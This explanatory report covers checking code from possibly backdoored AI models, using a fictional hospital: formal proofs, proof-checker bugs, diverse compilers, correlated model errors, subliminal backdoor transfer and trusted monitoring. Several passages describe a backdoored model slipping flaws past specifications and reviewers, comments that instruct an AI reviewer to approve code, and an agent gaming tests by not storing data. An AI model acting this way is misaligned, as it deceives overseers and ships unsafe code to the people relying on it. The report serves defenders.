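The hospital's programmers can estimate how often a detection rule misses attacks in the same way as with planted bugs. For a rule that should catch a downloaded script, they might prepare 20 versions of the attack that use different folders, file names and download tools. If the rule catches 18, it misses about 10% of the versions they thought of. If an adversary influenced the model that wrote the rule, the attack may come in a version they did not think of.

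Reading a detection rule helps a reviewer more than reading a report of no bugs in a program, because a rule is usually short and lists the conditions an event must meet. Each extra condition makes the rule match fewer events, so the reviewer can ask what each one is for. Limiting a rule to the temporary folder may be an innocent attempt to reduce false alarms, but it needs a reason that someone can confirm without relying on the model. An exception for one internet address or program name needs the same kind of reason.

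Adding an AI-written rule to the existing ones is also less risky than replacing an old rule with it. The old rules will still raise every alert they raised before, although staff may start to ignore alerts if the new rule produces too many false ones. Before replacing a rule with the model's version, defenders can run both on old logs and recorded attacks to find attacks that only the old rule catches.

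## Accepting AI-written code only with a machine-checked proof

Testing shows how a program behaves only on the inputs somebody tried, while a mathematical proof can cover every input, including a trigger that only the adversary knows. Defenders can therefore ask an untrusted model to write a program and prove that it follows a rule they have set. They then run a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step is logically valid. If the checker accepts the proof, they can rely on the program to follow the rule even if the model has a backdoor.

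*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) described this method for computers that have to run a stranger's program. The stranger finds the proof, which is the hard part, and the computer's owner only has to check it.

### A proof for a five-line loop

Suppose Alder Hospital's programmers want a function that adds up the numbers in an array, which is a list stored in consecutive places in memory. An array `a` of n numbers has positions 0 to n − 1. Reading position n would return whatever is stored next, perhaps part of a patient's record. The model writes this loop:

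```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The check then has five steps.

1. The programmers set the rule that the function may read position i only if 0 ≤ i < n. They also guarantee that the array has n entries.
2. The model adds a loop invariant, a statement that should be true whenever the loop is about to start another pass. Here it is 0 ≤ i.
3. The programmers' own software reads the code and works out what must be true for the function to obey the rule. It produces three statements: 0 ≤ 0, so the invariant is true at the start; if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n, so the read is allowed; and if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1, so the invariant is still true after the pass.
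4. The model supplies a proof of each statement.
5. The checker goes through the proofs on the programmers' machine. If every step is valid, they can run the function without any further checks on what it reads.

Suppose the model writes i ≤ n instead of i < n in the third line. This is a common mistake, and an adversary could easily make it on purpose. The second statement becomes "if 0 ≤ i and i ≤ n, then 0 ≤ i < n", which is false when i equals n. With ten numbers, the loop would read position 10, one past the end. A false statement has no valid proof, so the checker should reject any proof the model supplies. The model could not get around this by attaching the proof from the correct version, because the programmers' software works out the statements from the code it received.

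A trigger would not help the adversary. If the loop read past the end of the array only when the array contained a secret number, the proof would still have to cover that case. But the checker would accept a function that returned the wrong total, because the rule only covers reads.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied the method to four packet filters, short programs that decide which network messages an application receives. Each filter could read only the current message and a small area of working memory. The filters had 8 to 47 instructions, and checking each proof took less than 2.5 milliseconds. The core of the checker was about five pages of code, so programmers who did not trust it could write their own. Finding the proofs was much harder than checking them, and Necula doubted that his way of producing them would work for realistically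 sized programs.

### What the seL4 proof covers and what it cost

People have since proved much larger programs correct, but slowly. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. It is also relevant to sandboxes, because a program can escape a sandbox by exploiting a flaw in this core.

The seL4 kernel originally had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of C it covered. Designing, documenting, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including a lot of work on new tools. About 12 of those person-years went into verifying the kernel itself.

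The researchers wrote a formal description of what the kernel should do, then proved that the C code always behaves as the description allows. This requirement is far more demanding than "never read past the end of an array". If someone had added to the verified code a secret command that gave one program access to another's memory, the proof would have failed.

The project's main paper, *seL4*, assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct, so the proof would have remained valid even with a backdoor in one of them. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later closed part of this gap in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* by proving that the compiled kernel does what the C code specifies. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules.

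The seL4 project's own *Fact Sheet* reports that the proofs have grown to 1.3 million lines and that nobody has found a violation of a verified property since 2009. That is a strong record for a system that security researchers have had years to attack, although it doesn't count flaws in unverified parts. The proofs also need maintenance, because the project accepts no code change until they pass again.

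### How well AI writes verified code

Defenders in a conflict do not have 25 person-years, so the method is useful to them only if AI can write the proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested nine models on writing code that comes with a proof. The tasks used Dafny, a language designed for verified programs; Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs; and Lean, a programming language with a proof checker. In a separate test, DafnyBench, the models received finished Dafny programs and only had to fill in missing proof hints.

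| Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| Verus | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Lean (4,006 tasks) | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| DafnyBench (782 tasks) | 89.2% | 96.8% |

The sets contain different tasks, so the table does not show which language is easiest for AI. The models are also more than a year old, and progress was already fast. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score on DafnyBench in the original study was about 68%. The thesis also warns that DafnyBench does not test whether a model can build proofs inside a large existing project or repair a specification, which is the formal statement of what a program should do.

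The last column is more useful for defenders because they can give the same task to several models they do not trust and keep any program whose proof passes. The checker works out which answers are right, which defenders would have to do themselves with ordinary code.

By October 2026, AI was proving properties of widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, a verification company. The libraries already had test harnesses like those in the AI Cyber Challenge, and the team turned these into formal rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such harnesses and show that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally,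 with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, roughly 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that a compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of automated testing had missed, because a proof that a program never crashes cannot succeed while a crash is still possible.

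Never crashing is a much weaker guarantee than seL4's, however. A website whose password-reset links last forever need not crash at all.

### A correct proof that leaves the flaw in place

Suppose Alder Hospital's programmers write this rule for their password-reset page: "The site changes a password through a link only if it issued that link for that account." The backdoored model writes the page and proves that it follows the rule. The proof is correct, and any uncompromised checker accepts it. But the links never expire, which the rule allows because it does not mention time.

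The programmers could add "and issued it within the last hour" to the rule. The old code would then fail, since no proof could show that it rejects a link from last week. But the new rule does not require the site to cancel a link after its first use, so someone who finds the e-mail within the hour could change the password again.

The wording of a rule can also exclude flaws that nobody thought of. A login page might follow the rule "if the password is correct, let the user in" and still accept a secret master password for every account, because the rule doesn't cover incorrect passwords. If the rule is instead "let the user in only if the password is the one stored for that account", a page that accepts the master password can't be proved to follow it. Necula and Lee wrote their rule for packet filters similarly, listing the memory a filter could use and forbidding the rest.

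A machine-checked proof covers only the properties in its specification. For example, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved its compression code correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. That theorem alone doesn't establish that the program makes files smaller, because it would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged.

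In April 2026, a programmer had Claude attack the code for a weekend, without the proofs or any sign that they existed. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, more than 105 million test runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code. They did expose a crash in the part that opens archives, which no theorem covered. If a 156-byte file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, the program would try to reserve that much memory. The tests also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses.

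Mathematicians have had the same problem with AI-written proofs. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, many with machine-checked files. In about 38 of 290 files, the checked theorem was not the one the paper claimed, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). A proof checker cannot detect this mismatch because it checks the proof only against the formal statement.

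### Checking a proof that nobody understands

People can accept a proof without understanding it if they already agree on the formal statement. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He wrote it with Claude in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Novaknown reports that nobody could yet explain why the argument works. But Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, already had a reviewed definition of the hypothesis, so nobody had to rely on Claude for the statement.

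Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks he ran at MIT. He compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which a proof may assume without proving. His copies of Mathlib matched the official ones byte for byte, which ruled out a hidden change to Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. One separately written checker, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The Lean community then announced its "full confidence" in the proof, as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

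Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is reasonable for mathematicians, who can repeat the checks in other ways. Defenders who suspected that Claude had a backdoor would need to run the checkers themselves and read the results on a machine that Claude could not alter.

The manual for Lean distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be written to trick the system. It tells users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. For everyday work, a pair of blue ticks in the editor is enough. But the ticks can appear even when a proof relies on an unfinished proof elsewhere or on an invented axiom, so the manual also shows how to list the axioms a proof uses.

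A Lean file can also run code while Lean processes it, so a malicious file could attack the machine checking it. For proofs from a hostile source, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The defenders write the statement they want proved in their own file. Comparator processes the untrusted proof in a sandbox, exports it in a plain format and checks it outside the sandbox, where the untrusted code can no longer interfere. It then confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the defenders' file and uses only the axioms they allow.

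According to Lean's page for comparator, users must also not have compiled the untrusted file beforehand. A programmer who first opened the proof in an ordinary editor, which can compile it automatically, could already have lost control of the machine.

### Errors in proof checkers

Even a recommended check can fail. In the summer of 2026, people found several ways, often with help from AI, to make Lean accept false proofs.

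Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find an error in Lean's kernel, the central part that checks each step of a proof. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July, a malicious file could use the error to get any theorem accepted, including a false one. The file had to run in the same process as the kernel, which doesn't happen with comparator, so comparator users were safe.

They were vulnerable to the next bug. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open question about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a gap in how the kernel checked certain data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers published a fix one hour after his report, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel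 soundness bug #14576*.

Lean's notes (2026) on that fix state that the error could be exploited even through comparator. The separately written checker nanoda did not have it, but nanoda had an unrelated error, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Two checkers therefore protect less against an adversary than against accidents. Errors in separate programs will rarely affect the same proof by accident, but an adversary who knows one weakness in each can write a proof that uses both.

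In September, the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display its blue ticks next to a tiny, meaningless "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the bug to a function outside the kernel that cuts up text. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. That is a good reason to value nanoda's result, since nanoda is written in a different language.

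Lean now has a public site where anyone can submit a proof checker, and disagreements between checkers reveal errors (Lean presentation, 2026). Comparator can run the nanoda checker alongside Lean's kernel, but its example settings leave this option off, so defenders have to turn it on.

An adversary with a stronger AI might find errors like these first and keep them secret. Defenders cannot rule that out, but they can store every proof they accept and check it again whenever someone fixes a checker. A proof that passed only because of the error should then fail. Rechecking is quick compared with inspecting the code again, if nanoda can check even the longest proof in less than half an hour.

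### What defenders still have to trust

A proof takes the AI model off the list of trusted components, but other parts remain on it.

| Trusted part | What can go wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | It leaves out a requirement, such as an expiry time | Short rules that people can read, worded as "only if" |
| Proof checker | It accepts a false proof | Several separately written checkers, kept up to date |
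| Compiler and runtime | They turn proved source code into a faulty program | Proofs about the compiled program |
| Formal description of the processor and operating system | It differs from the real ones | Comparing it with real machines |
| Hardware | The chip is faulty or somebody has altered it | Nothing in the proof |

A corrupted compiler like Thompson's could add a flaw while compiling source code that has a perfect proof. One answer is a compiler with its own proof, such as the C compiler CompCert. In a study quoted on seL4's website, researchers used about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong code. They found none of the middle-stage errors that they had found in every other compiler they tested.

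The other answer is to prove things about the compiled program directly, as Anthropic and Theorem did. But their proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V processors, and most servers use other kinds. If the hospital compiles the same library for its x86 server, the instructions will differ and the proof will no longer strictly apply. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what he believes is the first published proof to cover a Linux process running a whole x86 program. His company is still working on a method that would scale to larger programs.

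Every formal description of a processor leaves something out. Necula and Lee ignored timing, which was harmless for their purpose but can matter for security. For example, a login page might compare a password with the stored one character by character and stop at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, so a proof that it does so would succeed. But an attacker who can measure tiny differences in response time could work out the password one character at a time.

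### Will proofs become routine?

Many people expect AI to make this kind of proof a normal part of programming. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Leo de Moura, who created Lean, discusses with Lorica the prospect of a fully verified software stack. In a later essay, *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) suggests that proofs could speed up AI coding. An agent could rewrite a program to run faster, and a proof would show that it still did its job.

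His own counterexample is a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed every test. Requiring a proof would have stopped the agent only if somebody had written down that the database must store the data it receives.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing specifications and formal models. In one case they discuss, an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate a software package into Lean, which led to 16 fixes for real bugs. They consider this a good way to find bugs, but it didn't establish that the package was correct, because the proofs were about the translation. A backdoored model could exploit this gap by leaving a flaw out of the translation and then giving a valid proof about the translation, while the flaw remained in the code that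 runs.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties of which program they have proved. He points out that the few past verification projects still had bugs, even though other experts had reviewed them closely. AI has increased the number of such proofs far beyond what those experts can review. He also doubts that anyone can define correctness for the parts of a program closest to its users.

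Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells the model that writes the proofs, and Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that helps customers with formal verification. But they disagree less than it first appears, because they are mostly discussing different things. The large results of 2026 mostly concern rules that apply to almost any program, such as "never crash", or statements that people had formulated long before, such as the Riemann hypothesis. The sceptics are mainly talking about requirements particular to one system, which somebody has to know and write down.

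AI can draft those requirements too, but then defenders have to trust the model again. The model that left the expiry out of the reset page could also leave it out of the specification, and the code would still pass the proof check. The benefit of requiring a proof depends on how much shorter the specification is than the program. Reading one page of rules is much easier than reading 10,000 lines of code, but a complete specification of a hospital website might be nearly as long as the website's code.

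Defenders can at least test a specification for gaps. The hospital's programmers could take a version of the page with a working one-hour limit, delete the limit and see whether they can still get a proof accepted. If they can, the specification doesn't require links to expire. This finds only the gaps they think to test for, just as planting flaws to measure a bug-finding tool tests it only on the kinds of flaws they think to plant.

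Programmers would get the most from proofs in small parts of the system with clear requirements. For example, the code that opens uploaded files should never crash or read outside its own memory, and the login page should let in only people with the right password. Proofs help much less with a detection rule, because programmers could prove that the rule matches every event of a certain form, but they can't write down the form of every future attack.

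## Second opinions from other models, tools and people

When defenders cannot get a proof for a piece of code, they can have another model, a code scanner or a person check it. How much this adds depends on how often the new checker misses the same flaws as the first. If an adversary has tampered with the tools, it also depends on whether that adversary could have had access to both checkers.

### Checking one compiler with another

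Thompson's corrupted compiler stayed corrupted even when its source code was clean. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) proved that a second compiler can expose such tampering. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998.

Suppose the programmers at Alder Hospital have a compiler, A, and what is supposed to be its source code. They also have an unrelated compiler, T, for the same programming language. In the simplest case, where A's makers say they used A to compile its own source, the programmers take three steps.

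1. They use T to compile A's source code. The resulting compiler, B, should behave as the source says, although its machine instructions will differ from A's because T translates in its own way.
2. They use B to compile A's source code again, which gives a third compiler, C.
3. They compare C with A, bit by bit.

If compiler A has not been altered, A and B are two translations of the same source, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Compiling that source with A produced A, and compiling it with B produced C, so A and C should be identical. If A contains Thompson's alterations, C will not contain them, because T did not add them when it compiled B, and A and C will not match.

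For the method to work, T must support the language as A's source uses it, and must have no hidden behaviour that affects this job. The compiler defined by A's source must always give the same output for the same input. The programmers also need a comparison tool they can trust. Wheeler recommends first checking that A can reproduce itself, and found that this check often fails because organisations do not record everything that went into the original. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

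Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. It exposed the one that was deliberately corrupted, and it also worked on GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. T can be slow and limited, since it only has to compile one program correctly. Defenders could also keep T secret, which would make it very hard for an attacker to prepare for the check.

### Why the method fails for model weights

A model's nearest equivalent to source code is its training program and training data. To copy Wheeler's method, defenders would have to train the model again on machines they trust and compare the weights. Developers rarely publish the data, and another full training run would be very expensive.

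Even with the data and the money to retrain the model, defenders would rarely get the same weights. Training splits arithmetic across many processors, so the order in which numbers are added can vary between runs, which slightly changes how the results are rounded. These differences grow as training continues. Two untampered runs can therefore produce different weights, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

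Even an exact match would show only that the weights came from that data. Defenders would still have to search the data for poison, and they could not read all of it the way a team of programmers can read a compiler's source code, because billions of pages go into a large model.

Defenders can compare what two models write, but even two models without backdoors will write different password-reset pages, so a person, a tool or another model has to judge whether each page is safe. That judgement can be wrong, and a second judge helps less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

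### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and putting the outputs to a vote. They assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested that assumption.

Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more. The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests.

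Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The shared failures occurred across both universities and came from similar misunderstandings. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

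Some supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and got much the same result. They gave the original specification to coding agents built on 23 models, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

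Many of these failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written by different agents in different programming languages failed on exactly the same tests.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group failed 419. Voting corrected mistakes that only one program in a group made, but if two programs shared the mistake about circles, the group would still give the wrong answer.

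Wheeler argues that Knight and Leveson's result does not undermine his compiler check, because two unrelated compilers are extremely unlikely to add the same hidden, self-copying code by accident. Code review by a model lacks this protection, since missing a subtle flaw is an ordinary mistake. An adversary who controls only the model that writes the code can therefore still succeed if an uncompromised reviewer misses the flaw.

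### How often models share mistakes

Using several models helps, but much less than it would if their failures were independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and then simulated votes among five solutions. Voting raised the average share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five solutions came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. The solutions failed together even more often on unusual inputs, where security flaws often lie.

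Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports this trend among more accurate models.

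Unlike Kim and colleagues, Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their test had failures less like those of other models. Both results may be right, because Kim's team looked at which wrong answer a model chose, while Nogueira's team looked at which tests a program failed and compared strong models with many weak ones. Defenders who want to combine the two best models available should therefore measure how similar that pair's failures are on their own kind of code.

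Researchers can express the overlap as a number of "effective" votes. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product descriptions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.36. The formula gives 21 ÷ 8.2, or about 2.6 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 votes on three sets of language questions.

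A majority vote can also throw away a right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer.

That last figure is encouraging for code review, because defenders do not need a majority. If one reviewer out of 15 reports a flaw and they can confirm it with a failing input, the other 14 votes do not matter. Following up every report means checking more false alarms, but it is also safer against tampering, since an adversary would have to silence every reviewer instead of just over half.

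### Two reviewers who each miss 10% of flaws

Suppose two models each miss 10% of the flaws in a program. The share that both miss is

share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses.

If two models each miss 10% of the flaws in a program with 1,000 flaws, the first misses 100. If their mistakes are independent, the second model misses 10% of those 100, and 10 flaws get past both. If their mistakes overlap and the second misses 60% of those 100, 60 get past both. The second review is still worth having because it cuts the missed flaws from 100 to 60, but that is six times as many as someone who assumed independence would expect.

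The 60% in this example is only an illustration. Kim's similar figure measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, not how often the second is wrong when the first is. Defenders could estimate the latter with planted flaws, but they would need many of them. If the first model misses 10 of 100 planted flaws and the second misses 6 of those 10, the second model's long-run miss rate on flaws the first misses could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

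*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains why the overlap can be large when one model writes the code and another from the same family reviews it. Such models share a design, training data and reward signals. Without a separate statement of what the program should do, the reviewing model also has only the code to go on. At Alder Hospital, it might find that the reset page works consistently but not check whether the links should expire. The programmers can reduce this risk by giving the reviewing model requirements they wrote themselves.

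*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The errors were of many kinds, and few defenders would be happy with a security review that missed more than 40%.

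The improvement may have come from the other model's ability rather than its different origin. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, and a cheap outside model did no better than the original. Song also lacks the raw output of the same-model reviews, so nobody can fully check their results.

All these figures describe accidental mistakes. As with Microsoft's scanner, an adversary with access to the hospital's reviewing model can test flaws against it and choose one it always misses, even if it rarely misses accidental ones. Wheeler's suggestion of a secret compiler applies here too, because an adversary cannot test flaws against a reviewer they do not know about.

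### How two models come under the same influence

Two models with different names may have the same origin, because many companies build theirs by fine-tuning an open-weight base model. If the base has a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, every model built on it may have that backdoor too. If Alder Hospital's coding model and reviewing model both came from that base, the hospital's name might cause the coding model to leave out the expiry and the reviewing model to approve the page.

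Models with different bases can still share training data, so poisoned files in a popular public repository could reach several of them. The planted text would only have to work in the two models that the defenders happened to combine.

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, which is a cheap way to pass on useful skills. Experiments on "subliminal learning" have shown that this can also pass on harmful traits, even when developers filter the text.

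### Passing on a preference through numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported the first of these experiments in 2025, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction. The student often began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

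The effect depended on the two models sharing the same base. Cloud's team saw no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises their explanation, which is that training a model to imitate a teacher moves the model's weights roughly towards the teacher's. If both started from the same weights, the student also picks up the teacher's other traits. In a model that started from different weights, training on the same numbers changes the weights in a direction that has little to do with the teacher's liking for owls.

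Researchers have since argued about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute, leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when those instructions were the same as in training and in 13% when the researchers removed them, compared with 9% for the original model.

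Feng's team agrees that LoRA strengthens the effect but disputes that it occurs only with LoRA. With about 26,000 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest LoRA addition named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. With far more data, training all the weights also passed on the preference.

Tang and colleagues found that transfer can occur without a shared base, in tests on small models with about a billion weights or fewer. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. Between two different model designs, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the transfer relies mainly on internal patterns specific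 to one model, which would explain why it is weak across families.

Like a fondness for owls, a backdoor can pass at least partly from one model to another through training data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student model with the same base on lists of numbers the teacher had generated, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names.

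In that test, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible next tokens. These contain much more information than the finished text, and outsiders who train on a model's published answers usually don't have them. The payload was also a change of language, which is far simpler than a subtle vulnerability. Still, the result shows that a developer cannot make a suspect model's output safe as training data just by deleting everything that looks suspicious.

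A model that shares a base with the suspect model, or was trained on its output, is a poor choice of reviewer. A model from an unrelated family is better, though it may still carry the same influence. Defenders should ask each supplier which base model it used and which models produced its training data, and treat a refusal to answer as a reason to choose another supplier.

### A weaker reviewer of known origin

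Defenders could also choose a reviewer whose history makes a backdoor less likely, such as an older model they saved before the adversary is likely to have interfered, or a small one they trained themselves on data they had inspected. AI safety researchers call using a trusted but weaker model to review a stronger one's output "trusted monitoring".

If defenders recorded a hash of the older model's file (a checksum that is very hard to forge), they can confirm years later that nobody has changed the weights, but this doesn't show that the training was clean. To trust the model, they also need to know who trained it and on what data, and to believe that the adversary had no access at the time. This is easier to believe of an adversary that did not exist yet than of a government that has run intelligence operations for decades.

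Wheeler's trusted compiler could be slow and limited because it had one well-defined job. A weak model's limits are more serious because code review is open-ended and a subtle flaw may be beyond the model's ability. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that, in tests of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models as reviewers, the small Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches at one setting. In 16 of those reviews, it described the defect but approved the patch anyway. Defenders who read the comments as well as the verdict would have had a chance of catching more than half of the wrong patches.

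The code under review can also mislead a clean reviewer. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents can replace human reviewers, concedes that a comment or variable name could instruct an AI reviewer to approve a change, and that nobody has fully solved this problem. The reviewer would be the weaker model, reading text by a stronger one that may know how to manipulate it. Defenders can delete comments before the review, but they can't delete all the names and text that the program needs.

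### People and code scanners

A conventional code scanner looks for patterns its makers described. It has no weights that someone could poison through training data, and writing "approve this code" in a comment has no effect on it. Its makers could still have been careless or dishonest, but defenders can often read its rules.

A scanner finds only what its rules describe. In its study of Chinese models, Booz Allen reported that standard scanners often missed the flaws. A scanner would probably also miss the hospital's reset links that never expire, unless the programmers added a rule requiring every link to expire.

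A person can notice the missing expiry without a rule, because people know what a reset link is for. People's errors may also be more varied than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But forecasting is very different from code review, and the comparison doesn't show how much people's errors overlap with those of models. People can also make the same mistakes as each other on the hard parts of a problem, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

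In the AI Cyber Challenge study, human experts caught many bad patches that had passed every automated check. Their job was easier than most reviewers' because each patch was a limited change meant to fix a known flaw. The study also treated their judgements as correct, so it can't show how many bad patches they accepted. Neither this study nor Booz Allen's measured how often a person or a scanner catches a flaw that an adversary designed to escape notice.

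Defenders can test their own staff and scanners with planted flaws, as they would an AI tool, provided the reviewers do not know which files contain the flaws. People should also write down their findings before they see any model's results. Song describes an earlier pilot in which AI reviewers who could see previous conclusions simply agreed with them. A tired programmer who has just read that a piece of code is safe may do the same.
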